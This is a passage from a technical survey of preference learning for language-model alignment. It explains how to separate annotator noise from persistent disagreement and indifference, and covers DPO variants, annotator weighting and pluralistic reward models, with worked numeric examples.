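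Developers already collect answers of this kind, and some use them in training. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, in which researchers used the reported strength of a preference to adjust either the target gap between two scores or the weight of a comparison. Both adjustments still produce one score per output and don't estimate how much voters disagree about it. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a voter takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel, without requiring an extra question.

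## Telling noise from disagreement

A vote on two outputs that splits 50–50 may mean that everyone is unsure, that people are firmly divided, or that many would rather not choose. If everyone is unsure, the split is mostly noise and either output will do. If people are firmly divided, it may be better to give different people different outputs. If many would rather not choose, the developer may need a better question or better outputs.

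In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota examine when answers about a single pair can distinguish noise from disagreement. They don't assume that utility is linear or that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Three quantities behind one vote

Suppose voters compare x with y. We record a preference for x as +1, a preference for y as −1 and no strict preference as 0. A voter may answer differently on different occasions, so each voter has an average answer m and a probability a of having no preference. The researchers define

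μ = average of m over voters,

τ = variance of m across voters,

α = average of a over voters.

Here μ is the direction in which the population leans, τ is persistent disagreement, and α is the share of answers with no strict preference. (The letters τ and α had other meanings in the previous section.)

The researchers assume that a voter with no preference picks either output with equal probability when the interface forces a choice. Output x then wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the votes. This share doesn't depend on τ or α, so unlinked forced choices can be used to estimate only μ, however many voters take part.

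| Population | μ | τ | α | Votes for x | Same answer twice | Would press "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between x and y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer x, half always prefer y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A lopsided vote can be just as ambiguous. If x wins 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4, but τ could be 0 if every voter picks x 70% of the time, or 0.84 if 70% of voters always pick x and 30% always pick y. It may also be that 40% prefer x and the other 60% have no preference, so nobody prefers y.

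The only limits are

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

These limits hold because the absolute value of a voter's average answer can't exceed the voter's chance of having a preference, so |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging over voters gives the limit on α. Since m² ≤ |m|, the average of m², which equals μ² + τ, is at most 1 − α. The researchers proved that every combination within these limits is possible, so a forced vote determines τ and α only if it is unanimous.

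### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question separates persistent disagreement from wavering. If we record two forced answers as +1 or −1, they differ with probability (1 − average of their product)/2. Two randomly chosen voters answer independently, so the average product is μ². For two answers from the same voter it is m², which averages μ² + τ over the population. Therefore

disagreement between two people = (1 − μ²)/2,

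disagreement of a person with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ)/2,

and the difference between them is τ/2.

Suppose two people disagree 40% of the time and one person changes their answer 10% of the time. Then τ = 2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6. The 40% disagreement rate implies μ² = 0.2, so τ could have been at most 0.8. The 10% rate also limits α, because voters with no preference contradict themselves half the time and so can account for at most 20% of the answers.

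Asking one voter two different questions, by contrast, shows how tastes vary across outputs but not how stable the voter's answer to either question is.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides half of the data needed for the test. Its ten participants reversed their choice in 32% of cases after three days. Two randomly chosen people disagree at most 50% of the time on average, so if other people were equally inconsistent on those questions, τ would be at most 0.36. We can't calculate τ because each participant judged replies to their own queries, so no two people judged the same pair.

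The test assumes that a voter's two answers are independent given the voter's m, which is doubtful because people remember what they said. If everyone is unsure, the true τ is zero and both disagreement rates are 50%. But if 40% of these voters repeat their first answer from memory, self-disagreement falls to 30% and the test gives τ = 0.4. In the example with 40% and 10%, if half of the second answers were copies, the true self-disagreement would be 20% and τ would be 0.4 instead of 0.6.

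A longer delay makes people less likely to copy their earlier answers, but it also gives them time to change their minds, which the test counts as noise. The developer can hide earlier answers, mix the repeats with other questions, and swap the two outputs' positions. Without the swap, someone who always clicks on the left reply would look perfectly consistent.

Even an accurate τ doesn't show why people disagree. It would be high if two groups held different values or if they interpreted the instructions differently. The researchers say that their test identifies stable variation and leaves its interpretation open.

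### Letting voters decline to choose

The share of voters who press a "no preference" button measures α directly, and the share who pick x minus the share who pick y gives μ. One answer per voter still doesn't reveal τ, because it can't show whether the voter would give the same answer again.

The button also protects against bias among voters with no preference, which a forced choice can hide. When forced to choose, these voters may favour the longer reply or the one on the left instead of picking each reply equally often. If they pick x with probability λ, the average recorded answer is μ + (2λ − 1)α instead of μ. Suppose 27% of voters prefer x, 33% prefer y and 40% have no preference. If 70% of those with no preference pick x because it is longer, x wins the forced vote by 55% to 45%, although more people prefer y. Randomising positions would remove a bias towards the left but not one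 towards length.

A single button still combines people who think both outputs are equally good with people who can't compare them or who refuse to answer. The developer can separate these groups by offering a different button for each, as Arena does with its options for a tie and for rejecting both replies. People may also press a button to save effort, so its share of responses can overstate how many people are indifferent.

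Developers have often discarded ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested keeping them in the training data. Adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse, because DPO treats one output in each pair as the clear winner. The researchers then used two older extensions of Bradley–Terry that allow ties. In one, by Rao and Kupper, the probability of preferring x is σ(gap − s), where gap is x's score minus the other output's and s is the smallest difference a judge can notice. Ties then train the model to give the two outputs similar scores. With these extensions, the ties no longer reduced performance, and they kept the model closer to its starting point. However, the researchers chose the tied pairs using automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people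 themselves report being indifferent.

### How many repeats it takes

Saravanan, Salla and Kota tested their methods on 360 simulated questions in three equal groups. In one group, both τ and α were 0.02, and the right action was to treat disagreement as noise. In another, τ was 0.35, and the right action was to personalise. In the third, α was 0.35, and the right action was to ask for more information. The groups had the same values of μ, so no method could distinguish them using only forced votes.

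Each question received 512 unlinked answers, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and the same number of answers with a "no preference" option. The rule chose an action based on whether the estimated τ and α exceeded 0.15. A developer with only unlinked answers could do no better than choose the same action every time, which was right for a third of the questions. Repeated pairs made it possible to identify the questions where personalising was right, and the "no preference" option did the same for those where more information was needed, so a developer needed both to recover all three actions.

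Repeated pairs give a noisy estimate for a single question. With 16 repeated pairs and an evenly split vote, the standard error of τ is about 0.25. The rule would misclassify about a quarter of the noisy questions as persistent disagreement and miss about a quarter of the real disagreements. With 64 pairs, it would still misclassify about one in six of the noisy questions. The option to decline is more efficient, since with 16 answers the rule would miss a high α about 5% of the time.

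*What Does Disagreement Mean?* also gives the number of answers per question that would guarantee a 95% chance of choosing the right action on all of these 360 questions. This takes about 81,000 unlinked answers, 20,000 repeated pairs, or 1,300 answers with the option to decline. Fewer would probably be enough, since the proof uses loose bounds. A developer who needs only the typical τ can also average over many questions, with a few repeats for each.

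The researchers simulated all the data from the model in their proofs, with independent repeats and fair coin flips. The results show that the formulas work when their assumptions hold, but not how often real voters meet those assumptions.

### Choosing the best of three

Repeating a comparison shows whether people's answers are stable, but not which outputs appeal to the same people. To learn that, a developer can use three-way choices, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues do in their work on correlated utilities. Suppose a and b are two formal replies, c is a casual one, and all three have normally distributed utilities with the same average and spread. Every pair then splits 50–50, no matter how the utilities are correlated.

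Asking voters to choose among all three replies can reveal the correlation between a and b. If the three utilities are independent, each reply is the favourite of 33% of voters. If the correlation between a and b is 0.8 and c is independent of both, c is the favourite of 43%, because voters who like a tend to like b, which splits their votes. If the correlation is −0.8, c is the favourite of only 27%, because most voters who dislike one formal reply like the other. With 400 voters, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these cases.

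The problem with pairs also occurs when the outputs have different averages. Even after we fix the scale and baseline of utility by convention, n outputs have n − 2 more unknown averages and correlations than pairwise win rates. For ten outputs, there are 53 unknowns and 45 win rates. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that for three or more outputs, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations always fit the same win rates.

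Their proof that three-way answers solve the problem is geometric. With three outputs, each voter is a point on a plane, and three lines divide the plane into six slices, one for each possible ranking. A pairwise vote measures only how many voters are on each side of one line. The share of voters in each slice also shows the shape of the whole cloud of points. To find these shares without asking for full rankings, the developer can combine pairwise and three-way answers from different voters:

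share ranking a, b, c in that order = share preferring b to c − share choosing b from all three.

For longer lists, the developer combines overlapping groups of three.

The researchers tested this on simulated voters by having models predict each voter's choice between two items from the voter's ranking of four others. When average utilities were equal and the correlations were random, a model trained on three-way choices was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the same kind of model trained on pairs. In another simulation, with unequal averages, both reached 95%, so pairs can sometimes be enough for good predictions.

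A model trained on pairs will produce correlations even when there are none. This reduced accuracy on real ratings of the most frequently rated films, where the correlated model trained on pairs was right 55–56% of the time, compared with 59–61% for a simpler model that ignored correlations. Training the correlated model on three-way choices raised its accuracy to 59–61%, matching the simpler model. Its correlations were plausible, though. For example, people who liked *Spider-Man* tended to like its sequel, and people who liked *Memento* tended to dislike *Pearl Harbor*.

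The "ternary preferences" that Chidambaram and colleagues recommend are also choices among three outputs, not comparisons of two outputs with a third answer such as "no preference". A "no preference" button would not replace the third output, because it doesn't show which other outputs the same voter likes.

Three-way choices can't replace repeated questions either. Each voter answers at a single moment, so a correlation may reflect stable tastes or passing moods. If every voter wanted formal replies on some days and casual ones on others, the share of voters giving each answer could be the same as in a population with two permanent groups. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that random noise affects each output independently, so any remaining pattern must come from lasting differences between voters.

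### The burden on the voter

For long outputs, most of the work is reading. The table compares several ways to ask about them.

| Question | Texts to read | Most bits per voter | What it adds to a single forced comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a "no preference" option | 2 | 1.6 | Share with no preference |
| Same comparison twice | 2, read twice | 2 | Persistent disagreement |
| Two comparisons that share an output | 3 | 2 | Which outputs the same people like |
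| Two unrelated comparisons | 4 | 2 | How tastes on two questions go together |
| Best of three | 3 | 1.6 | Which outputs the same people like |

The "no preference" option takes the least effort because it adds no reading. A best-of-three question requires about as much reading as two comparisons that share an output, and it works without identifiers, but the voter has to keep three texts in mind at once. Repeats require the most organisation, because the voter should come back later and the developer must recognise them. A developer could therefore offer "no preference" to every voter and ask only a small sample to return.

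### Response time

The time a voter takes to answer adds no reading and can help to separate firm disagreement from uncertainty. A common model in psychology, the drift-diffusion model, treats a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a boundary in favour of one option. Suppose the utility gap g sets the speed at which evidence builds up, and the boundaries are at distance h from the starting point. If we choose units in which the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

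average answer = tanh(hg),

average time = (h/g) × tanh(hg),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2h. Dividing the average answer by the average time gives g/h, which is proportional to the utility gap. The flattening of the Bradley–Terry curve cancels out. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses this ratio to learn preferences.

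Response times could also break the earlier tie in which, at β = 5, 10% of voters preferred x by 1 and 90% preferred y by 0.044. Under the drift-diffusion model, the voters who prefer x answer about 2.5 times as fast as the others. Votes for x therefore take about 12% less time on average than votes for y, and the developer can see this without knowing who gave which answer.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a method for recovering the average preference of a mixed population from unlinked answers and their response times. It can estimate the boundary from the same data, but it assumes that all voters have the same boundary. If some people are more careful than others, a slow answer may reflect caution more than a weak preference. According to the paper, standard alignment datasets don't yet record response times, although doing so would be easy.

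Evidence from real data is mixed. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) found that adding response times to choices clearly improved learning on benchmarks of image preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response times were only a weak signal of preference strength in its dataset of text comparisons, even after adjusting for each annotator's usual speed and the length of the texts. This is possibly because careless annotators answer quickly, which makes their random clicks look like strong preferences. Another possible reason is that people can take in an image at a glance, while the time they spend on two long replies may depend mainly on how much they read.

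## Training on answers linked by annotator

Standard DPO treats every answer as if it came from a different person, so keeping annotator identifiers makes no difference unless the training method also changes. Shirali and colleagues developed two modified versions of DPO that aim to make the trained model follow average utility instead of Borda scores. One needs only a second answer from each voter, and the other needs every group of voters to judge every pair.

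### A correction from pairs of answers

DPO infers the utility gap between two outputs, y and z, from how much training has changed their probabilities:

h = κ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − κ log(π(z)/π₀(z)).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and κ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. When a voter prefers y, the loss for that answer is −log σ(h), so training tries to make σ(h) match the win rate of y. (All the examples in this section use β = 1.)

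In a mixed population, the win rate is the average of σ over the voters' gaps, not σ of the average gap. Suppose half the voters prefer y by 4 and the other half prefer z by 2. The average gap is 1, and σ(1) is 73%. But σ(4) is 98% and σ(−2) is 12%, so y's win rate is 55%. DPO would infer a gap of only 0.2 from that win rate.

A Taylor expansion around the average gap ḡ shows where the difference comes from:

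win rate ≈ σ(ḡ) + ½ σ″(ḡ) V,

where V is the variance of the gap across voters and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The term with the first derivative vanishes because voters' deviations from the average cancel out. Since σ″ is negative when ḡ is positive and positive when ḡ is negative, disagreement moves the win rate towards 50%.

Ordinary DPO ignores the term with V. The corrected version adds it, so the loss for an answer preferring y becomes

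−log[σ(h) + (s/2) σ″(h) V].

The theory suggests a strength of s = 1, and s = 0 gives back ordinary DPO.

Shirali and colleagues proved that no method that fits a model by minimising a sum of losses over unlinked answers can reliably estimate V. With two answers per voter, a developer can train a second model to predict how likely one person is to give a particular pair of answers. The developer then asks this model about the same comparison twice. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that a random voter picks y both times, and J₂ the chance that they pick y and then z. The win rate is J₁ + J₂, and

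V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(h)².

The top line is the variance of voters' choice probabilities, which is a quarter of the persistent disagreement τ from the previous section. Dividing by the squared slope of the curve converts it into a variance of utility gaps. No voter has to answer the same question twice, so remembering an earlier answer is not a problem. But the second model must generalise from pairs of different questions to pairs of identical ones, which it may never have seen in training.

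The researchers tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. Three groups of equal size each had a different favourite position relative to the prompt, and each group's utility fell with distance from its favourite. Average utility was highest near the two outer favourites, but DPO favoured the middle one. With s = 1, the corrected version favoured the outer two, and larger values of s brought it closer to the best policy. The researchers did not test the correction on a language model.

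The correction can also fail, because knowing the variance is not enough to determine the average. Compare these two populations:

| Population | Preferences | Win rate of y | Chance a random voter picks y twice | True average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 70% prefer y by 1, 30% prefer z by 3 | 52.6% | 37.5% | −0.20 |
| Balanced | 50% prefer y by 1.65, 50% prefer z by 1.31 | 52.6% | 37.5% | +0.17 |

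Ordinary DPO gives a gap of 0.10 for both populations. With s = 1, the corrected formula matches the win rate at a gap of 0.17 (taking the solution nearest zero). This is almost exactly right for the balanced population, but it moves the estimate for the lopsided one further from the truth. With s = 3, the estimate is −0.45, which has the right sign only for the lopsided population. No value of s works for both, because the two populations produce the same data when each voter gives two answers about this pair. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that utility is linear in an embedding, so that answers about other pairs can supply the missing information.

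### When every group labels every pair

Now suppose the developer knows which group each voter belongs to, and one member of every group judges each pair. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that leads to the policy with the highest average utility (allowing for the drift penalty) as the data grow, a property called consistency. It uses only the pairs on which all n groups agree. If they all prefer y, the loss is

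−log σ(n × h),

and if they disagree, it is zero.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a group whose utility for y exceeds its utility for z by g picks y over z with odds exp(g). If the groups answer independently, the odds that all of them pick y rather than all picking z are the product of the groups' odds, which is the exponential of the sum of their utility gaps. That sum is n times the average gap, where n is the number of groups. The flattening of the Bradley–Terry curve therefore no longer distorts the result among unanimous pairs.

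In the example where pooled training chose medium summaries, the utility of medium minus that of short was 1, −3 and 1 for the three groups. All three groups agree only 9.4% of the time, but when they do, they pick the short summary 73% of the time. This correctly shows that short summaries have higher average utility, but using only these agreements discards more than 90% of the labelled pairs. The discarded share grows with the number of groups. If each group is equally likely to pick either output, three groups agree on a quarter of pairs and ten groups on one pair in 512.

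Shirali and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-3-8B with conversations from HH-RLHF and three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. The reward model's ranking agreed with average utility in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training. For models trained directly on the comparisons, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. However, the researchers redrew the three simulated answers to each pair until they agreed, so the experiment did not account for the data that would otherwise be discarded. For the medium and short summaries, redrawing would take about 32 answers per usable label, and real people might give the same answers each time they were asked.

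They also proved that direct methods, which train the language model on the answers without a reward model, cannot avoid the waste. With more than three groups and Bradley–Terry noise, any consistent direct loss must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the outputs only through the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to them.

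An example with three groups, whose gaps are g₁, g₂ and g₃, roughly shows the reason. If the first two groups pick y and the third picks z, the odds of this pattern against its exact reverse depend on g₁ + g₂ − g₃. This quantity helps show how the groups differ, but it isn't the average gap. A developer could combine several such patterns to recover all three gaps and then average them. A direct loss can't represent three gaps because it has only one number, h, for each pair.

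Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest training a separate reward model for each group. The developer averages the models' scores, uses the average to relabel the comparisons, and runs ordinary DPO on the new labels. This uses all the answers and is consistent if each group's reward model is accurate. But it requires an extra round of training for every group and enough memory to store all the models. The developer also needs to know the groups, perhaps from a questionnaire, and to have enough answers from each.

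### Which objectives comparisons can define

All these methods aim for average utility. Shirali and colleagues argue that comparison data leave few alternatives. Adding a constant to all of one voter's utilities doesn't change that voter's answers, so a sensible objective should rank outputs the same way whatever constant we add to each voter's utilities. They show that, under mild conditions, the only objectives that do this are weighted averages of voters' utilities and rules that rank outputs the same way as such an average.

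Suppose two voters value output a at 1 and 5, and output b at 2 and 3. Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities, ranks b higher, by 6 to 5. A rule based only on the worst-off voter's utility also ranks b higher, by 2 to 1. Adding 5 to both of the first voter's utilities makes a worth 6 and 5 and b worth 7 and 3. Both rules then rank a higher, although nobody's answers have changed. The average utility of a is higher in both cases.

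This seems to conflict with the survey by Halpern and colleagues, who conclude that two comparisons per voter can make it possible to optimise any social welfare function. The difference comes from the assumptions about utility. Ge and colleagues assume that an output with an embedding of zero is worth zero to everyone, and that all types have length 1. These assumptions give utilities a common zero and a common scale, so Nash welfare and the spread of utility have definite values.

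Some other objectives don't need a common zero. One is top-choice welfare, which values a set of outputs by the utility each voter gets from their favourite in the set. Adding a constant to one voter's utilities changes the value of every set by the same amount, so the best set stays the same. Top-choice welfare is therefore well defined as long as utilities have a common scale. The argument doesn't apply to it because it ranks sets rather than single outputs.

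### Weighting answers by person

A developer who chooses a weighted average must still decide how much weight to give each person's utility. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how much that choice depends on annotator identifiers. They assume that utility is linear in an embedding and that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the developer can set each person's weight separately for every question, standard training can reach any weighted average of the voters' types, but if everyone's answers count equally, at most one set of feature weights can match all the win rates.

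Here are two voters, Ana and Ben, and two comparisons. A positive gap means that the voter prefers the first output.

| Comparison | Ana's gap | Ben's gap | Average gap | Gap inferred with equal weights | Weight on Ana's answers that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.45 | 68% |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.42 | 42% |

With equal weights, training infers gaps of 0.45 and 1.42, and more answers would not change them. By varying Ana's weight from 0% to 100% separately in each comparison, the developer can get any gap between −1 and 3 in the first and any gap between 1 and 2 in the second. Every weighted average of Ana's and Ben's types gives gaps within these ranges, so some choice of weights always produces them.

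The table also shows why one fixed weight per person isn't enough. Ana needs extra weight in the first comparison, where her strong preference is on the flat part of the curve, and less than half in the second. To calculate these weights, the developer must already know both voters' gaps, and could then just average the gaps. The result is therefore better read as showing what identifiers make possible than as a training method.

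There is at most one exact fit, and often there is none. When there is none, standard training returns a compromise that does change with the mix of questions, as it did in the Pew surveys. But changing the questions is a poor substitute for choosing whose answers count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also report that if users face the same choices that the voters judged, a model trained the standard way gives each voter the same expected utility as a system that picks a random annotator for each choice and copies that person's answer. The system is more likely to pick people who supplied more labels.

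Identifiers also let a developer set a minimum welfare for each voter. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a voter's welfare as the gain over tossing a coin between the two outputs. Because this is a difference in utility, the unknown constants cancel. The developer maximises average welfare subject to every voter getting at least the chosen minimum, which amounts to giving extra weight to voters who would otherwise fall below it. A minimum of zero doesn't require a common scale, because each voter only has to do at least as well as with a coin toss.

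The researchers tested this on 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, fitting each person's weights on 15 features to that person's own choices. Some annotators did worse under standard training than they would have with a coin toss, and so did some when the developer maximised average utility. Setting a minimum prevented this but lowered the average, and a small number of annotators accounted for the drop. These results depend on the fitted weights, and one or two answers per voter would be too few to fit 15 weights for each person.

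### Keeping some diversity without identifiers

Even without annotator identifiers, a developer can do better than giving each output a single score. Two methods need only unlinked answers and are designed to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the models that prefer one output equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer the first output, for example, models with 70% of the weight should too. The developer then trains a language model with each reward model and can show users several answers, pick the model that best suits a user, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

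A small set of reward models can give a good approximation. If we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen voters, the average squared error in the predicted shares would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 voters. But nobody can observe a voter's complete preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt with known win rates. Halpern and colleagues instead add reward models one at a time, training each on the error left by the previous ones.

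They tested this on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 labels per comparison, one of which was labeled by models rather than people. Two to four reward models predicted the vote shares on new prompts better than any single fixed ranking, and the gains tapered off at around six. A single ranking is an easy baseline to beat because it can predict only 0% or 100% for each pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split, but it doesn't provide several distinct viewpoints to train on.

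Those viewpoints may not belong to anyone. In the earlier example, half the voters wanted formal, short answers and half wanted casual, long ones. A set with one reward model for formal, long answers and another for casual, short ones would match the 50–50 splits on tone and on length, but no voter wants either combination. Halpern and colleagues accept that unlinked comparisons can't reveal the true mix of preferences, and aim only for a mix that fits the comparisons. They also note that the set may get the shares wrong when people choose the best of three or more outputs.

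In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursue the more limited goal of producing each output roughly in proportion to the number of voters who like it best. If 60% of voters prefer *a* to *b*, their method outputs *a* 60% of the time, while RLHF and Nash learning without a drift penalty always output *a*.

With more outputs, the method relies on people voting for their favourite in every comparison that includes it. The share of people whose favourite is a given output therefore can't exceed that output's lowest win rate against any rival. The method calculates this upper limit for every output and sets the probabilities in proportion to the limits.

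Suppose 50% of voters rank three outputs a, b, c, 30% rank them b, c, a, and 20% rank them c, b, a. The upper limits are 50% for a, 50% for b and 20% for c, which add up to 120%. The method divides each limit by this total, so it produces a and b 41.7% of the time each and c 16.7% of the time. These figures are roughly in line with the true shares of favourites, which are 50%, 30% and 20%, and no output gets less than 1/1.2, or 83%, of its true share.

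But the same win rates fit a population in which 30% rank the outputs a, b, c, 20% rank them a, c, b, and 50% rank them b, c, a. In that population, c is nobody's favourite but still gets 16.7%. Kim and colleagues proved that with M outputs, no method that uses only win rates can guarantee every output more than 2/M of its share in all populations, which is 2% for 100 outputs.

They tried the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Every film got at least 49% of its proportional share on average across runs, while some films got nothing under RLHF. However, the chosen film beat a random one in only 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF. The differences were much smaller when they fine-tuned a language model on two sets of comparisons simulated by GPT-4.1. The lowest fraction of a proportional share was 14% for preferences about expertise, compared with 13% for DPO, and 50%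 for preferences about style, compared with 38% for DPO.

Both methods can also treat noise as disagreement. If everyone prefers a to b but one answer in five is a slip, b gets 20% of the votes. A calibrated set would include reward models that score b well above a, and the proportional method would produce b a fifth of the time, although nobody prefers it. Repeating questions to the same people could solve this problem, but adding more voters would not.
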